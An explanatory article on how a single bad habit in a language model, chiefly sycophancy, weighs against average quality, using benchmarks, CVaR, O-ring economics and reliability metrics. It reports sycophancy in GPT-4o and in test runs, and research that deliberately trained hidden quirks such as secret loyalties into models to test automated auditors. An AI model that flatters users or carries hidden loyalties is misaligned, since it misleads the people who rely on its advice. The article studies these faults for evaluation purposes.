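# Dealbreaker quirks in AI models, and whether the worst habit matters more than average quality

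## What is a dealbreaker quirk?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write sound code and summarise a contract accurately but still agree with whatever its user says. Someone who asks it whether a business plan is good gets a yes even when the plan is bad, so the answer is useless.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is a quirk, a recognisable behaviour that recurs across many conversations and comes from the model rather than from one prompt. A fault is a dealbreaker for a given user or deployer (such as a company that builds the model into its own product) if the model's strengths elsewhere don't make up for it. Sycophancy has been both a quirk and a dealbreaker. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because of it, as *Expanding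 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained.

"Dealbreaker quirk" is a working phrase, not an established technical term, though "quirk" alone does appear in research. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) use it in *AuditBench* for habits, such as flattery and self-promotion, that they deliberately trained into models to test whether an automated investigator could find them. Most quirks are not dealbreakers for anyone. For example, MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, imagine an assistant that keeps encouraging people to reflect on their values, which users find "mildly annoying" but not enough to make them switch. A high price or lack of support for a user's language can also be a dealbreaker, but neither is a quirk.

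### How a habit gets into a model

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. In *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model completing "to be or not to". If the model confidently predicts "the", training penalises the error and adjusts the model to make "be" more likely. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, which covers all later training, shapes how the model behaves towards a user.

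OpenAI describes two steps in its post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, the developer's system rates them, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward signal. Developers usually combine several signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weights they choose affect how the model behaves. A quirk can develop without anyone intending it. For example, if agreeable answers score slightly higher than blunt ones across millions of ratings, the model becomes more agreeable.

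A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, often hidden from the user, that the deployer places ahead of the conversation. CSET describes a period when the chatbot Grok kept bringing up conspiracy theories about South Africa because someone had tampered with its system prompt. The behaviour recurred, but it doesn't count as a quirk because it came from text the company could delete. Trained habits are more persistent. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a persona through either a system prompt or fine-tuning, then told them to break character. The prompted models dropped the persona easily, while the fine-tuned ones kept showing its traits.

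### How developers test for one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. Open-ended conversation rarely has an answer key, so testers often use a model-as-judge, a second language model that grades responses against written criteria.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) combines these pieces in a benchmark for sycophancy. One model plays a user who presses for a favoured answer over five messages, the model under test replies to each, and a judge grades the whole transcript from 1 (a pass) to 4. Under an ordinary system prompt, eight current models failed between 26% and 64% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the team wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and preferred versions that had already provoked it in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight. Under a system prompt that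 put accuracy first, the failure rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most sycophantic of the eight, dropped from 64.4% to 7.4%. So an instruction can greatly reduce a habit, at least in a test of this length, and the line between what comes from the model and what comes from the prompt is less sharp than the definition suggests.

LLM judges have quirks too. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work in which strong judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. It also cites evidence that judges favour text they generated themselves, and that a judge's grades can be highly repeatable but track human raters poorly. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) adds a recurring bias related to answer length. A judge would have trouble catching a quirk it shares with the model being tested. Some quirks are also missed because nobody looks for them.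 Lambert notes that public benchmarks often do not highlight the small changes developers make to a model's personality.

### Mild habits, local habits and rare disasters

People use "quirk" loosely for faults that differ in how often they occur and how much harm they do.

A mild habit does little harm each time it appears, even if it appears often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, the growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. A single mention did no harm, and the company treats the episode as partly comic.

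In the same case, the habit was largely confined to one kind of conversation. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt. It accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The habit looked rare when averaged over all traffic, but users who chose Nerdy saw it far more often. Habits confined to certain conversations can be much more serious than this one. The behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted included secret geopolitical loyalties, which may appear only when a relevant subject comes up.

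A rare, severe failure is a different kind of problem and may not be a habit at all. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies runaway responses, which go on far too long or repeat themselves endlessly. Ordinary prompts rarely trigger them, so average-case tests do not show them, yet each one is expensive. Tail risk is the probability and severity of such outputs, which are rare per query but occur at large scale. If a failure occurs once in a million queries, a service that answers 100 million queries a day will produce about 100 of them daily, while a test of 10,000 prompts will most likely produce none.

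Any of these faults can be a dealbreaker for someone, but they require different evidence. A few dozen ordinary conversations will expose a frequent habit. A local habit appears only in certain kinds of conversation, so the test has to include those. Finding a rare failure requires either an enormous sample or a method that searches for the failure while tracking its probability.

### Three separate claims

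The idea that a model's worst habit matters more than its average quality contains at least three claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

- People judge models by their worst trait. This is a claim about psychology, and experiments on users can test it.
- A model's usefulness depends on its worst trait. This concerns the work the model does, whatever anyone thinks of it; economists have a model of the extreme case in O-ring production, where the qualities of the parts multiply and one bad part lowers the value of all the others.
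- Developers should measure the worst trait and train against it. This is advice, and it depends on what the effort costs and what else it changes.

A sycophantic assistant can still give helpful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting a stock, with or without chatting to an AI first. The assistant gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the chats brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. When the experimenters made the assistant more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, although their choices ended up no further apart than those of people who had not chatted. These were short decisions in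 an economics experiment, so we can conclude little from them about someone who confides in a chatbot for months.

Conversely, a model that invents one legal citation in every long brief might please its user until a judge looks it up.

The advice to developers does not follow automatically from the other two claims, because fixing one trait can damage another. In the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, the accuracy-first prompt that removed most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy also made it cold. On the 110 scenarios that tested whether a model acknowledges what the user has shared, its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Anyone measuring only sycophancy would have seen a clear improvement. A second prompt, which the team tuned by hand to its own criteria, avoided most of this damage but removed less of the sycophancy.

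### Mean, worst trait, CVaR and worst case

Much of the disagreement about worst habits is about how to combine many scores into one, and four summaries matter most. The mean is the ordinary average. The worst-trait score is a model's lowest score when a tester scores each trait separately. The other two summaries use loss, a number for how bad a reply is. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a given share of the worst replies, such as the worst 5%. The worst case is the single largest loss.

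Suppose assistant A scores 8 out of 10 on each of five traits, and assistant B scores 10 on four of them and 3 on the fifth. B has the higher mean, 8.6 to 8.0, but its worst score is 3, while A's is 8. A user can prefer A without any special concern for worst traits. The fifth trait counts for 20% of the mean when all traits are weighted equally, and A moves ahead once that trait counts for more than two-sevenths, about 29%. If the fifth trait is honesty, a user who cares somewhat more about honesty than about each of the other traits could prefer A on a plain weighted average.

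A dealbreaker is stricter than a heavy weighting because it sets a minimum score. A user who accepts nothing below 5 rejects B however many 10s it has, while a user whose minimum is 2 might well choose it. The worst-trait score also depends on how the tester divides up the traits. If the tester merges the trait where B scores 3 with one where it scores 10, averaging them to 6.5, B's worst-trait score more than doubles with no change in its behaviour.

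The second example is about replies instead of traits. One assistant makes a small mistake in every reply, for a loss of 1 per reply. Another makes no mistakes in 95% of its replies but has a loss of 10 on each of the other 5%. The table adds two assistants whose bad replies are rarer.

| Assistant | Mean loss | 5% CVaR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1 on every reply | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of 10 on 5% of replies | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
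| Loss of 10 on 1% of replies | 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| Loss of 10 on 0.4% of replies | 0.04 | 0.8 | 10 |

The assistant with the occasional bad reply does better on average than the one with the constant small fault, with a mean severity of 0.5 rather than 1. It does much worse on the 5% CVaR, the mean severity of the worst 5% of replies, where it scores 10 and the other scores 1.

CVaR ranges between the measures in the other two columns. It becomes the worst case as the share shrinks towards zero and the mean as the share grows to cover everything, according to *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026). The choice of share therefore matters a good deal, as the bottom rows show. Once bad replies are rarer than 5%, the worst 5% includes all of them plus some faultless ones, and the 5% CVaR is twenty times the mean. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026)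 makes the general point that CVaR then moves exactly with the mean. In the last row, the assistant with the rare disasters scores better than the constantly mediocre one even on CVaR.

The exact definition needs some care too. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) starts from the value at risk, the smallest number t such that the loss is at most t with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the share of interest. The simplest formula for CVaR averages all losses at or above that number. For the assistant in the second row the value at risk is 0, since exactly 95% of its replies have no loss, so the simple formula averages over every reply and returns 0.5. A more general formula, from Rockafellar and Uryasev, avoids the problem:

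CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α }

Here L is the loss and E is the expected value. When α is 0.05, any t from 0 to 10 gives 10, the intended answer. The difference matters in practice for language models because judges tend to grade on short scales and many replies get the same score.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) computed the mean and CVaR for eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 901 socially sensitive prompts. The two measures put the models in the same order except for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose means were almost equal (0.46 and 0.45) and whose CVaR scores were 3.50 and 3.78. These results seem to support a weaker claim than the one the paper argues for, that averages hide the failures that matter. *SHARP* also found that its data could not separate some neighbouring models. It proposes a use for the scores that is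 closer to the idea of a dealbreaker, which is to set a tolerance and exclude every model whose CVaR exceeds it, whatever its mean.

CVaR does not distinguish a habit from scattered accidents. An assistant that gets every question about drug doses badly wrong, where such questions make up 5% of its traffic, has the same mean, CVaR and worst case as one that goes equally wrong on a random 5% of all questions. A novelist could use the first for years without trouble, but a pharmacist could not use it for doses at all. The second would occasionally fail both of them. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction by splitting a model's errors into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Quirks belong with the bias, and to find one a tester has to record which replies failed as well as how badly.

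## When does one weak part decide the value of the whole?

How much a language model's worst trait limits its usefulness depends on how its qualities combine. If they add up, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, but if they multiply, a weak part also reduces what the strong parts contribute. The economist Michael Kremer worked out what multiplication would mean for firms and their workers in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), and other economists now apply the theory to AI.

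### Kremer's theory of production

Kremer's O-ring theory takes its name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because it launched at a temperature that made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In his milder examples, garments with slight flaws sell at half price, and a company with an excellent product can fail because of bad marketing.

The theory describes a firm whose product requires n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, q, is the expected share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's handling of the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who works perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is

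E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α governs how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone works perfectly. The part that matters for weak links is the product of the q's, which we can call Y.

The argument relies heavily on the assumptions that different workers' mistakes are independent and that a firm cannot substitute quantity for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

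Under this formula, a careless worker makes everyone else's care less valuable, because each worker's contribution is proportional to the product of the others' skills. Kremer imagines halving the skill of every worker in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting. Output and the return to skill in all the other tasks both fall by 75%, so the people who do those other tasks have less reason to train.

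By the same logic, workers of similar skill should end up in the same firm. Suppose two workers have a q of 0.9, two have a q of 0.5, and each firm needs two people. If the good workers pair up, the two firms produce 0.81 and 0.25, a total of 1.06. Mixed pairs produce 0.45 each, a total of 0.90. A firm that already has one good worker gains the most from a second, so it bids the most for one. Kremer suggests this is one reason secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks.

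This is weaker evidence for multiplication than it looks. Kremer acknowledges that each of the patterns the theory fits could have other causes. The prediction about matching also holds for any symmetric production function in which better colleagues make a worker's skill more valuable, including functions in which one weak worker does much less damage than under multiplication. So when good workers cluster together, we can infer that their skills are complements, but not how much damage one weak worker does.

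### What multiplication implies for the weakest part

In the formula, raising any q by 1% raises Y by 1%, whether that q was the best in the firm or the worst. A small absolute increase in q raises Y by Y/q per unit, which is larger where q is smaller. So there is a case for repairing the weakest part first if a given absolute improvement costs about the same everywhere, but not if improving that part is expensive enough. The Challenger disaster therefore doesn't show that a firm should always start with its weakest part.

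A product with ten parts of quality 0.99 and one of 0.60 has a Y of 0.54. Raising the weak part to 0.61 adds 0.0090 to Y, while raising one strong part to 1.00 adds 0.0055, so the same improvement is worth 1.65 times as much at the weak part. If it also costs twice as much there, the money raises Y more when spent on the strong parts, at least until they reach 1.00. But perfecting all ten strong parts raises Y only to 0.60, while perfecting the weak one raises it to 0.90. As long as no q exceeds 1, Y can't be higher than the lowest q.

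If the same total quality were spread evenly, each of the eleven parts would be at the mean of that set, about 0.95, and their product would be 0.60. The uneven product is only about a tenth worse, although its worst part is far below any part of the even one. Most of the even product's loss comes from the number of parts, because a small shortfall compounds eleven times.

Ranking products by their worst part can give the wrong answer. A product with eleven parts of quality 0.94 has a value of 0.51, less than the 0.54 of the uneven product, whose worst part is only 0.60.

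The weak part has more effect on the value of the whole as its quality approaches zero. If its quality is 0.05 and the other ten parts are still at 0.99, Y is 0.045, whereas eleven equal parts with the same mean quality would give 0.33. If its quality is exactly zero, Y is zero regardless of the other parts. In these terms, a dealbreaker is a part whose quality for a particular user is at or near zero, or low enough to keep Y below the minimum that user will accept.

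The product has a practical advantage over the worst-trait score because it doesn't depend on how the work is divided into tasks. Kremer points out that waiting on tables could count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the check) with a q of about 0.99 each. The product is the same either way, but the lowest score rises from 0.97 to 0.99 even though the waiter is no better.

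### From the average to the minimum

Under a strict minimum, the worst part alone sets the value. The uneven product is then worth 0.60 and the even one 0.95, a much bigger gap than under multiplication. Improving the worst part raises the value only until another part becomes the worst, and improving any other part adds nothing.

The average, the product and the minimum all belong to one family, the generalised mean:

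M(p) = [(q₁^p + q₂^p + … + qₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much weight low values get. The table applies it to the uneven product, which has ten parts at 0.99 and one at 0.60.

| Exponent p | Name | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Towards +∞ | Maximum | 0.99 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.955 |
| Towards 0 | Geometric mean | 0.946 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.935 |
| −10 | | 0.76 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 0.60 |

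The geometric mean is the nth root of Y, so for a fixed number of parts it ranks products exactly as multiplication does. In this example it almost equals the ordinary average. Even at an exponent of −10, the score is well above the minimum. Anyone who cites O-ring production to argue that a model's worst trait decides its value is relying on a rule that usually behaves more like an average than a minimum, unless one quality is very low. A strongly negative exponent might still be right for some uses, but it would need its own evidence.

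A system can depend more on its weak parts at one stage and more on its strong parts at another. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a theory of why some countries are so much richer than others, includes both cases. It treats the inputs to production as complements, so trouble at any point in the chain is costly. But consumers can easily replace one final good with another, so GDP depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy.

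The strict minimum can also arise from the way failures overlap. Suppose each q is a chance of success, so the weak part of the uneven product spoils 40% of attempts and each strong part spoils 1%. If the strong parts fail only on attempts that the weak part also spoils, 60% of attempts succeed, which is the minimum. If no two failures coincide, their rates add up and only 50% succeed. If failures are independent, 54% succeed, which matches the multiplication rule. A tester who knows only the separate failure rates can't tell which case applies.

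### When a person takes over what the AI does badly

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job that a worker shares with machines by multiplying together the quality of each task. The tasks are quality complements, meaning that doing one better makes quality in the others more valuable. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so handing a task to a machine frees time for the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

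In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas models a worker who spreads h hours evenly over n tasks, where the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets. A firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, θ. After the machine takes over k tasks, the worker can spend h/(n − k) hours on each remaining task instead of h/n.

Suppose there are five tasks, with units chosen so that the worker's original quality on each is 1. Total output, the product of the five qualities, is then also 1. If a machine takes over one task and does it at quality θ, the worker has 25% more time for each of the other four, and their combined quality rises to 1.25⁴, or 2.44. Total output becomes 2.44 × θ, which is an improvement whenever θ is above 0.41, so output can rise even if the machine does its task less than half as well as the worker did.

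That figure depends heavily on the assumption that 25% more time makes a task 25% better. A worker who already does the other four tasks almost perfectly gains little from extra time, so a bad machine makes the product worse. The effect should be larger in jobs such as negotiation or diagnosis, where attention is scarce and the work has plenty of room to improve.

Multiplication can also lead a firm to adopt tools together rather than one at a time. In the same five-task example, if the machine matches the worker's original quality (θ = 1) but each automated task costs 1.6 units of output in rent, automating one task leaves 2.44 − 1.6 = 0.84, less than the original 1. Automating two gives the worker five-thirds of the original time for each of the remaining three, which raises output to 4.63, or 1.43 after rent. The firm therefore rejects either tool alone but rents both together. Gans and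 Goldfarb call this bundled adoption, and it can happen even when the machines' quality improves smoothly.

The same theory explains why a task that AI does badly can raise the value of the person who does it. Suppose a worker does five tasks, four of them at a quality of 0.80. A one-point improvement in the fifth adds 0.41 points to the whole, since 0.80⁴ is about 0.41. If AI then does those four at 0.99 but cannot do the fifth acceptably, the same improvement by the worker adds 0.96 points. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who drew this inference from Kremer in 2015 and wrote that making some steps more reliable "increases the value of the remaining human links".

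Pay may not rise with a worker's contribution. Gans warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker contributes more but the firm also has a better alternative to the worker. Imas adds that a more productive workforce can shrink if customers don't buy much more when prices fall. Gans also lists evidence of lumpy adoption among the data researchers should collect, so the bundling result is best treated as a prediction for now.

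According to the theory, how much a language model's weak part matters depends on which tasks the user wants it for. The weak part limits what the model can do alone and determines which work people still do. But it doesn't affect a firm that wanted the model only for the other four tasks.

### Chains of steps that nobody checks

AI agents increasingly carry out several steps in a row before anyone looks at the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement. If each step succeeds independently, the chain's probability of success is the product of the steps' success rates. A worker checks only the final output and, if it is wrong, runs the chain again. The expected human time is therefore the time spent writing the prompt and checking the output in one attempt, divided by that product.

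A long chain of steps can fail often even when each step is usually done well. Twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed only 36% of the time, and at 99% each, they will all succeed 82% of the time. Still, an example from Demirer and colleagues shows that a single bad step need not rule out a chain.

| Step | Human time by hand | Human time per AI attempt | AI success rate |
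|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| Final | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |

If each step is assigned separately, the preparatory and middle steps are cheaper by hand and the final one is cheaper with AI, for a total cost of 35.4. Giving AI all three costs 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. The AI fails the middle step seven times in ten and completes the whole chain only about once in four attempts. Giving AI the whole chain is still by far the cheapest arrangement, because each failed run costs only 4 units of checking and the worker avoids 25 units on the preparatory step. Raising the middle step's success rate from 0.30 to 0.90 would cut the cost by two thirds, to 5.2.

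The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows with the same four steps. AI does two of them fairly well (8 units by hand, 6 per AI attempt, success rate 0.7) and two badly (6 by hand, 3.5 per attempt, success rate 0.3). If the good and bad steps alternate, AI is not worth using anywhere, and the work takes 28 units. If the two good steps are next to each other, one check covers both, and the total falls to 24.2. The workflows have the same average success rate, the same worst step and the same product of success rates, so none of these measures would show the difference.

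Improvement can have abrupt effects for the same reason. In the workflow with adjacent good steps, raising AI's success rate on them from 0.50 to 0.60 changes nothing, but just above 0.61 the firm hands both steps to AI at once. In the alternating workflow, the firm doesn't hand them over until the rate reaches 0.75.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which work AI can do with records of what people use Anthropic's AI for. The steps AI carries out occur in runs far more often than chance would produce, and people are more likely to use AI for a step than for similar steps elsewhere when AI also does the neighbouring ones. When the steps that suit AI are scattered through a workflow, people use AI for a smaller share of its steps. A language model put each occupation's tasks in order for one of the two datasets, but the results also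 hold in the other, where practitioners documented the order. These patterns of use fit the theory, but the data do not directly measure how much harm a weak step does.

The calculation holds only if the final check catches every bad result and each attempt is independent of the others. A recurring quirk can violate both conditions. The person checking a report might approve a bad one because it flatters them, and if a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, retrying will never produce a good run.

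When someone inspects the work between steps, it matters where in the sequence a fault occurs. In a variant of the theory, Kremer considers a workshop like Rembrandt's, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the work so far was acceptable. The most skilled worker comes last because a late mistake destroys the most work, while a bad canvas wastes only the canvas if somebody notices it in time.

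### Where one success is enough

In some work, one good part makes up for the failure of another. Kremer's example is a pair of pilots, one of whom is a backup, so the flight goes wrong only if both fail. If the four workers above, two with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5, were pilots, pairing the good ones together would give success rates of 0.99 and 0.75, while two mixed pairs would give 0.95 each. Mixed pairs are therefore best here, whereas pairing workers of similar quality was best under multiplication.

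Searching for proofs is a more extreme case, because a failed attempt can be thrown away. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported that these results solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. The model produced roughly one such group for every eleven problems tried. An assistant that failed at ten out of eleven flight bookings would be useless, but mathematicians interested in the 372 lose nothing from the other 3,600 or so.

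The attempts also took few resources. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). They took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The model then wrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If a proof isn't checked this way, a mathematician has to read it, and a subtly wrong proof can waste a lot of their time.

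The average still matters in such cases, because across many problems the number solved is the success rate times the number tried. How badly an attempt fails doesn't matter, since a wildly wrong proof and a nearly right one are worth the same if a computer rejects both. Within a single problem, only the best attempt counts, which is the maximum at the top of the table of generalised means.

We can write down the condition for this. Let p be the chance of success, V the value of a success, and c the cost of an attempt and its check. If the check catches every failure, an attempt is worthwhile when pV > c. At the success rate of the October release, about 9%, a solution has to be worth about eleven times the cost of an attempt. If a share u of failures slips through and each does harm H, the condition becomes

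pV > c + (1 − p) × u × H

If one failure in a hundred goes undetected and does ten times as much harm as a success does good, then at a 9% success rate the expected harm roughly equals the expected benefit, even before counting the resources spent on the attempts. This reasonably describes a model that suggests drug doses to patients who cannot check them. The same success rate would be fine for a model that suggests candidate molecules to a laboratory that tests every one.

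### When a model's traits multiply

Kremer's tasks are separate, so a firm can give one of them to somebody else. A trait such as honesty affects every reply, so a user can't replace it and keep the rest of the model. This makes a bad trait harder to work around than a badly done task, but it doesn't show that traits combine by multiplication.

One weak trait can decide the value of the whole only when a single use depends on all the traits. Someone who asks for working code and a candid review of its design needs both skill and candour in the same conversation. If they instead ask for code on Monday and a poem on Tuesday, the values of the two uses add up, and a bad poem doesn't make the code less useful. A realistic calculation would multiply the trait scores within each use and average the results across uses.

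The fault also has to reduce what the other traits are worth, rather than subtract a fixed amount from the total. A goblin in a metaphor subtracts a small fixed amount, since the explanation around it is as accurate as before. But when an assistant approves every business plan, its knowledge of markets has no effect on the answer, so sycophancy makes that knowledge nearly worthless.

Users and deployers can often make up for a model's weakness. If a lawyer looks up every citation, the ones a model invents waste time but don't cause a disaster. A deployer can add a system prompt, a filter or a second model that checks the first one's work. Kremer's rule that quantity can't replace quality is much less reliable for software than for chefs, because running software twice costs little. But a second model doesn't help with a fault that both models share.

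Finally, it must make sense to multiply the scores. Kremer's q is the share of value retained, so zero means that nothing is left, but a judge's mark out of 10 has no such meaning. In the earlier comparison, assistant A had five 8s and assistant B had four 10s and a 3. If we read the marks as shares of value, the products are 0.33 for A and 0.30 for B, so A scores higher. But if a trait with a mark of 0 still leaves 20% of the value, and the other marks are spaced evenly up to 100%, an 8 becomes 0.84 and a 3 becomes 0.44. The products are then 0.42 for A and 0.44 for B, so B scores higher. The same change of scale would not change a ranking by ordinary averages.

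An experiment could test whether a particular fault reduces the value of a model's work by a fixed amount or by a fixed percentage. Researchers would give people a strong model and a weak one, each with and without the fault, and measure the value of the finished work. If the loss is a fixed percentage, the stronger model loses more. For example, a fault that halves value takes 0.45 from a model worth 0.9 but only 0.2 from a model worth 0.4. Such a fault would therefore do more damage as the rest of the model improved, even if the fault itself got no worse.

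## How does a repeated failure differ from scattered errors at the same rate?

Two assistants can fail equally often and still suit different work. Suppose a scattered assistant has a 10% chance of failing each time it tries any task, while a fixed assistant always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. Both will score about 90% on a benchmark that runs each task once.

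The two assistants' results differ when they try a task more than once. If someone checks each answer and allows three attempts, the scattered assistant fails all three on only 0.1% of tasks (0.1³), while the fixed assistant still fails on 10%. But if the same task comes up eight times and every answer must be right, the scattered assistant succeeds on 43% of tasks (0.9⁸) and the fixed one on 90%.

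### Two ways to score repeated attempts

Researchers have a measure for each situation. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. The first came from code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced the second for work that has to go right every time. If p is a model's success rate on a given task, then

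pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With a single attempt, both equal ordinary accuracy. For any given accuracy, failures scattered evenly across tasks produce the highest possible pass@k and the lowest possible pass^k. If the same tasks fail every time, both measures stay equal to accuracy however large k is, which is the lowest possible pass@k and the highest possible pass^k. Real models fall between these limits, and their position shows how much of their failure repeats.

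Raising a model's accuracy to the power k can replace k repeated runs only if the runs are independent, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes. For a whole benchmark, every task must also be equally hard for the model. The table compares this shortcut with reported results. The GPT-4o row is an old result that *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites, and the next two rows come from a list of benchmarks that the blogger arachnemag compiled in *AI's Reliability Gap*. The last two are from *One Success Isn't Reliability*, in which Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, twenty times.

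| Model and test | Accuracy | k | pass^k if failures scatter evenly | Reported pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail service | 61% | 8 | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, banking support | 37% | 4 | 2% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, tax questions | 78% | 5 | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra, business tasks | 58.3% | 20 | 0.002% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3, business tasks | 57.4% | 20 | 0.002% | 17.6% |

In four of the five rows, the model repeats its successes far more often than it would if its failures were spread evenly across tasks, so the failures must be concentrated on certain tasks. The tax result is the exception, either because failures on tax questions are spread much more evenly than in the other rows or because someone calculated the second number from the first.

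The models in the last two rows resemble the imaginary pair. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same accuracy, but Astra completed nearly half the tasks on all twenty attempts and Kimi fewer than a fifth. Kimi solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, so a company that could check the results and retry might find it very useful, while one that wanted an agent to handle refunds unattended would do better with Astra. Even the first company should discount the 93.9%, because Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt, and a real company can't undo a refund sent to the wrong customer that way.

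Coding agents show the same mixture of repeated and scattered failures. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were two to three times lower when agents had to succeed on all three attempts (pass^3) than when they had to succeed on at least one (pass@3). For an agent with 45% accuracy, the drop would be ninefold if failures were scattered evenly across tasks, and there would be no drop if the agent failed the same tasks every time.

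All of these are estimates from a limited number of runs, and too few runs can miss a scattered failure. A model that fails a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes more generally that succeeding in every one of N runs does not establish a success probability of one, nor does failing in every run establish a probability of zero.

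### Retries, votes and extra copies

Simple methods can reduce scattered errors, but most of them do nothing about a habit. Users can retry, or they can have the assistant answer several times and take the most common answer, which doesn't require a checker. On yes-or-no questions, a vote of three cuts the scattered assistant's error rate from 10% to 2.8%, since at least two of the three answers have to be wrong. The fixed assistant is still wrong on 10% of questions because it repeats the same wrong answers.

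Voting can also make a habit worse. If a model gets a particular question right 40% of the time, a majority vote over three answers lowers that to 35%, and larger votes push it towards zero, making the model consistently wrong on that question.

A second model helps if it fails on different tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the classical results on combining models assume independent errors, while agents built on language models often share training data and fail together. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, gave 13 agents three attempts at each of 18 tasks in a class labelled "divert". Only two agents got any of these tasks right on all three attempts, and the better of them did so on two tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash failed every attempt. These scores show that the agents did badly on the same tasks, but not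 that they made the same mistakes. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* makes the stronger claim that models from rival laboratories fail identical tasks in identical ways, and that upgrading to a new version doesn't help. Toloka sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

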